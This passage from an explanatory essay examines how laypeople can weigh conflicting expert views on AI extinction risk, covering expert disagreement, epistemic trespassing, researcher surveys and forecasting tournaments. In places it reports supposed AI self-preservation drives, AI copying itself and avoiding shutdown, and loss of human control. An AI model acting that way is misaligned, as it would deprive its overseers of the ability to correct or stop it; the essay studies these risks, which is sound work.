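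If ten more experts had each reached the conclusion independently and were as reliable as the first, Ruth would multiply her odds by 3 eleven times, a factor of 177,147, and would be practically certain. Real experts are usually only partly independent. Suppose the second expert checks the first one's reasoning, and agrees 90 percent of the time when the first is right and 60 percent when he is wrong. Then the second expert's agreement multiplies Ruth's odds by 1.5, and her credence rises to 0.53. Goldman says that an expert can add weight either by using separate evidence or by examining a colleague's reasons closely enough to catch a mistake.

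Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that the company's more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Their agreement is some evidence, but much less than their number suggests, because they work for the same company and discuss the subject with one another. People who fear AI also have a reason to join a company they think is careful, as Coxon did.

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist and podcaster, makes a broader version of this point. He traces the fear to a few overlapping subcultures of the early 2000s whose members spent years asking what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence. He thinks that after ChatGPT came out, they began to assume somebody would, without having learned how. If he is right, thousands of worried people may have taken their opinion from a handful of writers. This is harder to say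 of Hinton and Bengio, who made their names by building neural networks.

However, Hinton's *Newsnight* answer shouldn't count as a second estimate. Hubinger had produced the figure, and Hinton said it wasn't unreasonable. Hinton thinks nobody knows how to estimate the risk, so he might well have said the same of 5 or 20 percent. His answer supports the view that the danger is serious, but gives almost no support to that particular figure.

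Sceptics can copy one another too. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an AI researcher recalls assuming, before the deep-learning boom began in 2012, that colleagues must have good reasons for not worrying about extinction. After ten years in the field, the researcher thought the main reasons were cultural and historical. If many researchers made that assumption about each other, many experts could be calm without any of them having examined the question. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which extinction didn't make the top ten concerns, but Martin would still need to know how many of the respondents had thought about it.

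Martin would do better to point to LeCun himself. If LeCun is as good a judge as Hinton and reached his view independently, his disagreement divides Ruth's odds by 3 and puts her back at 0.2.

### Prizes, interests and track records

Ball reports that Senator Bernie Sanders cited Hinton's Nobel prize and told *Newsnight* that people would have to be morons not to listen when the experts say such things. Goldman counts prizes and degrees as evidence because he regards them as another form of agreement, in which the people who award them vouch for the recipient's command of the field. But the Turing committee vouched for Hinton, Bengio and LeCun alike. The Nobel committee didn't assess Hinton's opinions about extinction. Ball also says that Hinton's claims about conscious AI make cognitive scientists despair.

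To illustrate how experts' interests can affect their conclusions, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. A reader who knows no chemistry can still discount the company-funded studies' favourable results to some extent.

Jesse Singal, a journalist, thinks people make this adjustment badly when they read about AI. Newport had written a column in the New York Times that contrasted the worried subculture with calmer figures such as Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Singal replies that Huang has more reason than anyone to oppose a panic about AI. He also tells readers not to discount the worried people for being odd, though many of them are, with their sex parties and very long blog posts. (He discloses that he gives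 money to effective altruism, a charity movement closely linked to this community, and knows some of the people.)

Singal is right that a person's private life has no bearing on whether machines are dangerous. But Newport would still have a reasonable point about independence without the remarks about strangeness, because people in a close-knit group are more likely to have copied one another's views.

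LeCun has interests as well. He has left Meta and started AMI Labs, a new competitor to the big technology companies. El Destape reports that he worries less about extinction than about those companies shaping regulation to protect themselves from new competitors. He may still be right, but Martin shouldn't treat him as a disinterested professor.

It is hard to say whether Anthropic's staff have an interest in exaggerating the risk or in playing it down. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", since both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Ball adds that a product that could end civilisation must sound impressively powerful. But few companies would choose to tell investors that they have no plan for controlling their main product. Coxon gave up his job, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could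 speak more freely. This is good evidence that they mean what they say, but Ball never doubted their sincerity.

Peter Sandman, a consultant who advises organisations on talking about risk, has a more useful suggestion for convincing sceptics, which is to find an expert who generally leans their way but disagrees with them on the point at issue (Sandman, 2017). For Martin, that could be Marcus, who thinks the industry exaggerates but still found Coxon's account plausible. Ruth's brother could look at the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and which says that the systems now in use can't take control of humanity.

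Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anybody there on the day will be able to look up and see. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a layperson can tell that she knows something, even without understanding how she makes them.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have a superb record of getting neural networks to work, but that is different from a record of predicting what much more capable machines will do to people. AI researchers' long-range predictions have erred in both directions, expecting progress to be both too fast and too slow. According to Prospect, some of the field's founders in the 1950s expected machines with human-like powers of thought within a couple of decades. Bengio says he used to expect AI to take decades or centuries, and now thinks it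 might take only a few years. Soon after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, Newport wrote that the best coding models seemed to struggle with anything beyond basic demonstrations. By September 2026, Singal was writing that a large and growing share of programmers were supervising AI agents that did the programming.

The experts' claims will be hard to score. Suppose Ruth thinks it equally likely that the risk over the next ten years is 10 percent, as Hinton suggests, or zero, as LeCun does. If everyone is still alive in 2036, she should still give Hinton's figure a 47 percent chance of having been right, because surviving the decade was likely either way. Predictions about the next year or two are more helpful. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. People will be able to check whether they are, although "could" also allows for the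 possibility that they won't be.

### Whose field is it?

Martin could ask what each person is an expert in before asking who is the better expert. Nathan Ballantyne calls judging matters outside one's competence "epistemic trespassing". His main example, in *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne 2019), is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel prizes for chemistry and peace and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could cure the common cold. When medical researchers tested the idea and found that it didn't work, Pauling accused them of fraud.

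Ballantyne says an expert needs enough of the relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it. He calls a question hybridized if answering it takes evidence or skills from several fields. Explaining what killed the dinosaurs, for example, takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. The question of whether AI will kill everyone is at least as hybridized. Machine-learning researchers know most about what people can build and how training shapes a system's goals. Philosophers have done most of the work on the claim that most goals give an agent reason to seek power. Security engineers know about containing hostile software, and biologists know what a designed virus could do. Forecasters have studied how to put probabilities on events that have never happened.

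Nobody in the dispute is an expert in all of these. When Hinton told *Newsnight* that an AI could design "very nasty viruses", he was speaking as a layman. Talking Points Memo credits Marcus with the general point that most worried insiders know very little about the fields where they imagine the catastrophe starting. But LeCun is not a virologist either, and he needs grounds for thinking that an AI won't design such viruses. Ball, who calls the fears fantasies, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, another well-known sceptic, have commented on as many fields outside their own as Hubinger has.

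Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute, as people reasonably say of astrology. But biology and security plainly do have something to contribute here.

She could also say that the evidence from her own field settles the matter. This defence works better for sceptics than for believers, because the argument for catastrophe depends on every one of its premises. A computer scientist who could show that nobody will ever build a superintelligence could reject the argument without knowing any biology. So Newport can fairly ask, from within his own field, how anyone would build one. Ballantyne replies that if somebody had conclusive evidence, it would be odd for the experts to go on arguing. LeCun is arguing with the two people who shared his prize, so Martin can't assume that machine learning has settled the question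 in his favour.

An alarmed engineer can't use this defence, because knowing about neural networks doesn't establish the other premises. But he can make a conditional claim. Ballantyne doesn't object to an expert saying that if biologists think such a virus is possible, a future AI could probably design it.

The third defence is that her skills transfer to the new field. Ballantyne describes an experiment in which boys shot BB guns at an underwater target. The boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth. But that was a small change, and skills often fail to transfer across larger ones. In another study, researchers asked schoolchildren how old a ship's captain is if there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on board. About three quarters of the children gave a number. Talking Points Memo complains that AI researchers swap percentage estimates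 of the chance of human extinction without any framework for calculating them. It links the habit to venture capital, where investors fund ten wild plans because one of them might succeed. If that is right, the researchers are applying a way of thinking to a subject it doesn't suit.

*Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, asks who decides where a field's boundaries are. This is difficult with a subject as new as superintelligence. If people who write about AI risk are the only experts on it, they can treat every critic as a trespasser, and anyone who thought the subject was nonsense would never have joined the field. Newport believes Yudkowsky does this. He quotes Yudkowsky as saying, when an interviewer mentioned sceptics like Newport, that he had to tell "these Johnny-come-lately kids to get off my lawn." One of Newport's readers replied that Yudkowsky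 meant only people who had never heard of any AI except chatbots and so couldn't imagine a different kind.

Ballantyne thinks people have to trespass into other fields to answer most important questions, but should work with someone from the other field when they do. Levy and Varley think, in *Mind the guardrails*, that trespassers have the evidence and skills they need more often than most philosophers suppose. But they say that even then a trespasser must know whom to defer to and take the existing debate seriously. By this standard, Martin should give more weight to an AI researcher who has worked through the problem with biologists and security engineers than to a more famous one who hasn't.

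### What deference can justify

Goldman calls his conclusion mixed, "a cause for neither elation nor gloom." A more pessimistic paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that laypeople can reliably improve their beliefs by weighing rival experts. That pessimism seems about right for the dispute between Hinton and LeCun, because their prizes don't show which of them to trust and their predictions can't be scored yet. A layperson who adopts one man's view is probably choosing the one she already liked.

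She might settle on a figure in between. If LeCun's "zero concerns" means one chance in a million, the ordinary average of his figure and Hinton's is about 5 percent. But some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of the odds, the square root of their product, which gives about one in 3,000. Both methods are reasonable, yet their results differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

Even so, averaging rules out some positions. To use the ordinary average and still give extinction a chance of only one in a thousand, Martin would have to give Hinton's opinion about 1 percent of the weight and LeCun's about 99 percent. Nothing in Goldman's five sources justifies such a lopsided split.

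Suspending judgment about which expert is right is easier to defend, and it fits what Ruth has already told her brother, that she doesn't know. But it doesn't justify acting as if LeCun is right. If one competent engineer says a bridge is safe and another says it has a one-in-ten chance of collapsing, a passenger may not know which to believe, but she has good reason to want the bridge closed until somebody finds out.

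LeCun's opinion also doesn't justify Martin in calling the books' argument nonsense. Sandman warns that experts' opinions are mostly second-hand, because many experts haven't read the key studies and rely on what colleagues say about them. Unless Martin finds out whether LeCun has read the books, he may be relying on someone who hasn't read them either.

Hinton's estimate is a bigger problem for Ruth's brother than he realises. He is 95 percent sure that AI will kill everyone, and Hinton's 10 percent is much closer to Ruth's view than to his. To reach 95 percent by deferring to prominent thinkers, he would have to rely almost entirely on someone like Yudkowsky and treat Hinton as far too optimistic. Hinton doesn't share his conclusion, so he can't cite Hinton's Nobel prize to support it.

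Ruth's brother also can't rely on Hinton to settle what governments should do. Sandman says that technical experts deserve no special credibility on questions of values and policy, and whether a one-in-ten risk is worth taking for the sake of new medicines is such a question. Ruth's brother can quote Hinton as a reason for caution, which is what Hinton asked for on *Newsnight*. To be accurate, he should tell Ruth that Hinton, one of the people who know most about neural networks, thinks there may be a one-in-ten chance of disaster within a decade but admits he is guessing.

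## Surveys of what experts believe and what they know of the argument

Ruth's brother and Martin each chose a famous expert who agreed with him. That is harder to do with a survey of AI researchers in general. The newest large survey is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed authors at the main AI conferences since 2016. It collected these answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

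### What researchers and forecasters estimate

AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent gave at least a 25 percent chance.

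The median was 5 percent in 2023, so it doubled in a year. But people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a few changed answers can move the median a lot. If two dozen of the 1,489 people who answered in 2024 had said 5 percent instead of 10, the median would have been below 10. The mean rose much less, from 16.2 percent. Grace and her colleagues say in their peer-reviewed report on the 2023 survey that between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance, depending on the wording. Researchers probably became more worried, but by less than the doubled median suggests.

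A quarter of the 2024 answers were 1 percent or lower. But about three quarters of the researchers put the chance of losing humanity's future at 1 percent or more, which few people would call negligible. This agreement contradicts Hanania's conclusion, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field can't agree on anything, and it is enough to support Bostrom's claim that the subject deserves a closer look.

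Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90 percent of the 2023 answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. Martin's estimate of one in a thousand is near the bottom of this range, and Ruth's brother's estimate of 95 percent is above it. Roughly one researcher in twenty, or more, answered zero, which is even lower than Martin's estimate. At most about one in twenty answered above 70 percent.

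In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict things, asked its panel of AI experts how likely AI is to kill more than 10 percent of the people alive within a five-year period by 2100. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert's answer depends on how fast AI improves. The median estimate is 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10 percent if by then it can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

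The institute published no unconditional figure, though it would presumably lie between 2 and 10 percent. Anything that killed everyone within five years would count as a catastrophe by this definition, so the panel's figure for sudden extinction can't consistently be higher than its figure for catastrophe. The panel therefore looks less worried than the AI Impacts respondents, but the two questions differ. AI Impacts also counted futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, and it set no deadline.

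"Catastrophe" can mean much less than this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The 272 experts thought that five risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome even if people took sensible precautions. One of the five was inequality and unemployment, so the experts can't all have been thinking of extinction. They also weren't independent in Goldman's sense, because the method is meant to let them influence one another.

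Ruth could ask a chatbot, and it would probably answer 10 percent too. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models in November 2026. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including the published surveys. If so, they are like the guru's followers, and Ruth shouldn't count their agreement as further evidence.

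### How far to trust the figures

AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10 percent. After it removed the people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. Of those who answered, 51 percent put the risk at 10 percent or higher. Among all invited researchers, that share could be anywhere from about 5 percent to about 95 percent, depending on how the nonrespondents would have answered. The true share is very unlikely to be near either limit, but the survey can't rule out a moderate bias in either direction.

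AI Impacts thinks its sample also probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where it finds researchers' addresses. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former employees of such companies. One put the chance of extinction at about half and another at 10 percent or more. These interviews have a different sampling problem, because Palisade approached people through its own contacts and admits that those with something to say were more likely to agree.

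Critics also object to the question itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* complains that asking researchers for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity. AI Impacts, whose *FAQ* answers doubts about its methods, can point out that four wordings of the question got similar answers, which shows that the exact words matter little. That doesn't fully answer the complaint, because all four wordings prompt respondents to think of the disaster.

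One way to avoid that is to ask people what worries them and let them answer in their own words. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers that did this, and only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. But a person can think there is a 10 percent chance of disaster this century and still worry more about fake videos this year. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

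A bigger difficulty, as with Hinton and LeCun, is that building AI and forecasting are different skills. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the first report on the 2023 survey, warns readers of this. In the 2024 answers, for example, researchers gave 2042 as the date by which there was a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for machines being able to take over every occupation. The definitions differ a little, but hardly enough to explain a gap of 56 years. If phrasing can move a date that far, researchers' estimates of the probability of extinction should have wide error bars too.

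The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that one group said far too little is known for an estimate. Others called the risk low, while three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a Swedish university, put it at 60 to 80 percent. The experts who gave no estimate are suspending judgment, as Ruth is, and they know much more about computers than she does.

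### Field's survey

An estimate is more informative from someone who has thought about the argument than from someone who has just heard the question. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tried to measure what experts know of the argument. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, about 10 percent. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest were about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the AI safety researchers on a Cambridge fellowship, which funded the survey.

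Respondents rated how well they knew eight terms, four from ordinary machine learning and four from AI safety, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The safety terms were the alignment problem, instrumental convergence, scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) and coherent extrapolated volition (the idea that an AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed).

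| Safety term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount, or know it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

The middle column is the remainder after the other two. It matters because Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent of the experts had "heard of" instrumental convergence, and anyone who reads only the abstract is likely to repeat that. In the results, 21 percent is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. At least 37 percent knew something about it, and some of the remaining 63 percent had heard the name. Nearly two thirds of these experts still knew nothing beyond the name of an idea that the books' argument depends on.

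Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements, which Field drew from interviews Vael Gates conducted with about a hundred AI researchers around March 2022. Gates presented the standard arguments for existential risk to each researcher and asked for their views. Field transcribed 42 of the interviews, used the language model Claude to extract the objections, and rewrote the top nine as statements.

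The answers formed two clusters, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". In the first, people who thought future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. In the second, people who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control also tended to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. People in the first cluster generally wanted AGI (defined here as AI that beats the best human scientists at research) sooner, and they knew less about AI safety.

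These clusters of opinions don't divide the experts neatly into two camps. On average, the academics leaned slightly towards agreeing both that future AIs will have no goals of their own (3.09 on a scale where 3 is neutral) and that advanced AIs will develop drives (3.35). Among all respondents, 43 percent thought the risks overstated, but 77 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, since someone can think Yudkowsky exaggerates and still want people to work on the problem.

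### Does scepticism come from unfamiliarity?

Respondents who were more familiar with the term "instrumental convergence" tended to be less inclined to think the risks were overstated. The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

In the conclusion, Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but a correlation of −0.23 is weak. Squaring it gives about 0.05, so differences in familiarity account for about 5 percent of the variation in how overstated people think the risks are. If all 111 people answered both questions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.40 to −0.05.

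A few safety researchers may account for much of the correlation. Their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh (1.57, 1.29, 4.71 and so on), so there were probably seven of them. They very likely knew the jargon, and they averaged 1.57 for the statement that the risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for the academics. If all seven knew "instrumental convergence" well, a rough calculation from the published averages puts the correlation among everyone else at about −0.1 or closer to zero.

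A second comparison is somewhat more robust. Of the respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. The first group was probably about 26 people, of whom four agreed. It included seven safety researchers, whose average was too low for any of them to have agreed. Without them, four out of nineteen agreed, or 21 percent. That is still about half the figure for the rest, but if four more of the nineteen had agreed, the two figures would have been about the same.

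Even a solid correlation wouldn't show that unfamiliarity makes people sceptical, because the causation could run the other way. People who start to fear AI are more likely to read about it and pick up the vocabulary than people who find the idea silly. Similarly, people who know what Mars in the seventh house means are more likely than astronomers to believe in astrology, but nobody thinks learning the terms would convince the astronomers. A sceptic could equally use Field's data to argue that alarm comes from not knowing how AI works, since the most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

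Knowing a term isn't the same as understanding an argument. About 43 percent of the experts had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, which means choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on the training data. Many of them probably do this every week without using the name. Similarly, 51 percent expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AIs, but only 37 percent knew more than the name of instrumental convergence. So at least one expert in seven expected such drives while knowing at most the name. Some may have worked out the reasoning for themselves, and others may have taken the idea from films like *The Terminator*. Asking about terms doesn't show which, or whether those who know the term could explain why Thorstad thinks the argument falls short.

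Field's best test of the inference was a small experiment. Partway through the survey, respondents read one of four passages, chosen at random, and then rated the nine statements again:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell that sets out the worry about alignment
- part of "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies
- a vivid near-future scenario from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
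- a WIRED article about preventing the misuse of AI, which didn't mention extinction and served as the comparison.

Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but none of the passages had a statistically significant effect. Readers found Russell's the most plausible. If scepticism came mainly from never having heard the argument, a clear statement of it by Russell, who co-wrote the leading textbook, should have had a larger effect. But the passages took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 of the 111 respondents continued past them, or about 22 per passage. With so few readers, the experiment could have missed a shift of half a point on the five-point scale.

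Some readers had a reason for rejecting their passage. One complained that it extended a trend line from a graph, and said the same logic would eventually give transistors smaller than the smallest length physicists think meaningful. The researchers Gates interviewed had also just heard the standard arguments when they raised the objections that Field later used. They may have heard a poor summary, but their doubts can't have come simply from not knowing there was an argument.

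Gates also noticed that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material by people in their own field to philosophical writing. A researcher who has never opened Bostrom's book may therefore be avoiding it because it is philosophical, whatever she thinks of its conclusion.

Field's survey gives Ruth a reason to be careful with expert opinion. When a machine-learning researcher tells her the fear is overblown, there is a fair chance he has never looked closely at the argument, and she should ask him whether he has. A researcher who puts the risk at 20 percent may not have looked closely at it either.

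### The comparison with opponents of GM food

Research on genetically modified food seems to support Field's suggestion. In 2019 Philip Fernbach and several colleagues published "Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most". They asked adults in the United States, France and Germany how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they understood it, then gave them a true-or-false quiz on science and genetics. The stronger people's opposition, the worse they tended to do on the quiz and the better they thought they understood the subject.

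Martin resembles the GM opponents in Fernbach's study because he is very sure of himself and has read nothing. Ruth's brother, who thinks a video has taught him how AI will kill everyone, looks more like them in his fear of a new technology, so each man could cite the study against the other.

Fernbach's team could treat strong opposition to GM foods as a mistake, and measure how extreme someone's view was by its distance from the scientific consensus, because scientists broadly agree that the GM foods on sale are safe to eat. AI researchers have no such consensus. A quarter of them put the risk at 1 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 25 percent or more. A quiz wouldn't help much either. Knowing textbook genetics helps someone judge whether a modified tomato is dangerous, but Hinton and LeCun would both get full marks in a quiz on neural networks and still disagree about extinction.

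Even among the public, the pattern doesn't hold for every issue. Fernbach and his colleagues found it again for gene therapy but not for climate change, where they suspected that people's politics mattered more than what they knew. It may or may not hold for AI.

The study does show a weakness in Field's method, which was to ask people to rate their own knowledge without testing it. If Fernbach's team had done the same, the strongest opponents of GM food would have looked like the best-informed people in the sample. Experts rating their knowledge of a named term are probably more accurate than shoppers rating their grasp of genetics, but nobody tested whether they are.

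Martin and Ruth's brother can check fairly easily how well they understand the dispute. Martin could write down how Russell answers the point about pulling the plug, and Ruth's brother could write down why Thorstad thinks a capable machine might not seek power over humanity. If either of them can't, he understands the dispute less well than he thinks, whichever side is right.

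## Experiments on whether reading and discussion change minds

Martin could read all three books and still put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand. Field's passages had no reliable effect on the experts, but they took less than five minutes to read. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice given sceptics much more time, first four months in 2022 and then eight weeks in 2023.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

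From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 89 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events a year or two ahead. Participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and argued with one another. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

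The median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3 percent chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13 percent and 0.38 percent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views.

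Some readers thought the sceptics had never had a proper chance to be convinced. Scott Alexander pointed out that many participants hadn't met the arguments about AI before and had to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions. One participant hadn't noticed anybody with much expertise in machine learning. Another said people posted less as the months went by.

### Eight weeks with the other side

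The institute designed its next study partly to test these complaints. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in March 2024, describes the study, which ran through April and May 2023.

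The study team chose eleven sceptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent. The eleven people on the concerned side were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. The team found this group partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

The sceptics prepared by reading Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a series of blog posts about how AI could transform the world, and other material on existential risk that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. Most of them also attended three one-hour question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view. Between calls they argued on an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on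 this, more than most people would need to read all three books, while the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

They were estimating the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
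| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so as a group they hardly moved. Five raised their estimates because they had changed their minds, and four lowered theirs. On the concerned side, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised one. The sceptics may not have caused all of that drop, since three of the six said they had become more hopeful because governments and the public were reacting to GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released.

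Martin's estimate of one in a thousand is the same as the sceptics' median at the start. He could fairly tell Ruth's brother that people who shared his opinion did the reading and still held it afterwards. But they could then give reasons for it, while Martin can cite only a podcast and LeCun.

At the end, participants had to write the best arguments on each side. The sceptics' case for concern listed much the same points as the concerned group's: progress has been fast, alignment is hard, instrumental convergence is likely, and competition makes companies careless. One sceptic, arguing the other side's case, accused his own team of "smug dismissiveness". Rosenberg and his colleagues conclude that misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreement. They were judging short written answers, though, and they allow that deeper understanding might take longer. Some participants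 did complain that the other side had misunderstood them.

The study also started with people who were hard to convince. The sceptics had still given estimates below 1 percent after four months of argument in the tournament, so the group probably excluded anyone whom that much argument could persuade. Someone new to the argument might react quite differently.

### Where they still disagreed

Both groups expected very capable AI. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. They disagreed about how long AI would then take to get far ahead of humans at everything, how often its goals would lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every person, and how well society would respond.

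The difficulty of killing everyone explains only part of the gap. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the medians were 1 percent and 32 percent.

Differences over timing seem to explain more of the disagreement. The median concerned participant predicted that AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic predicted 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30 percent chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. The concerned group gave 40 percent.

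These sceptics weren't dismissing the subject. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought governments should respond to a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity the same way they would to a 25 percent chance.

The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. The sceptics doubted that anyone could forecast the future with a long chain of theoretical steps, and said they would take more notice if an AI system actually did something dangerous. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 events that might settle the disagreement by 2030. One of the best was that METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even so, they expected that finding out whether this happened would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points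 to 21.5.

Part of the reason is the same arithmetic that applied to Martin. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently think they have more than a one-in-ten chance of ending up above 1 percent.

Both groups also said they would learn a lot from finding out whether their own peers had changed their minds. The researchers suspect this is mostly sensible, since a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably seen something new. But it could also keep a whole group from changing its mind, if each member waits for the others to go first.

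This kind of stubbornness also appears outside arguments about AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents on many subjects. About 34 percent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent gave answers too complicated to classify.

### How their forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. AI had improved faster than either group expected, and the superforecasters had been further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

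| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all 38 questions, the worried experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, partly because some questions favoured the superforecasters. Both groups expected green technology to improve faster than it did, and the experts were further off. Expecting slow change worked better for hydrogen than for AI. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual price was $7.50.

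The correlations between accuracy on these short-run questions and estimates of long-run extinction risk were all close to zero. Someone who expected AI to win a mathematics medal later than it did can still be right about whether AI will cause human extinction.

Sceptics who are calm because they expect AI to take centuries to displace humans have less reason to trust that timetable now that AI has reached milestones years before they forecast. The results do less to weaken the view that people will fix dangerous systems as they appear, although sceptics who hold it may now have to expect those fixes to come faster.

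### Talks, headlines and short arguments

The closest thing to an experiment on the newest book took place at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and others, and the audience had another 13 minutes.

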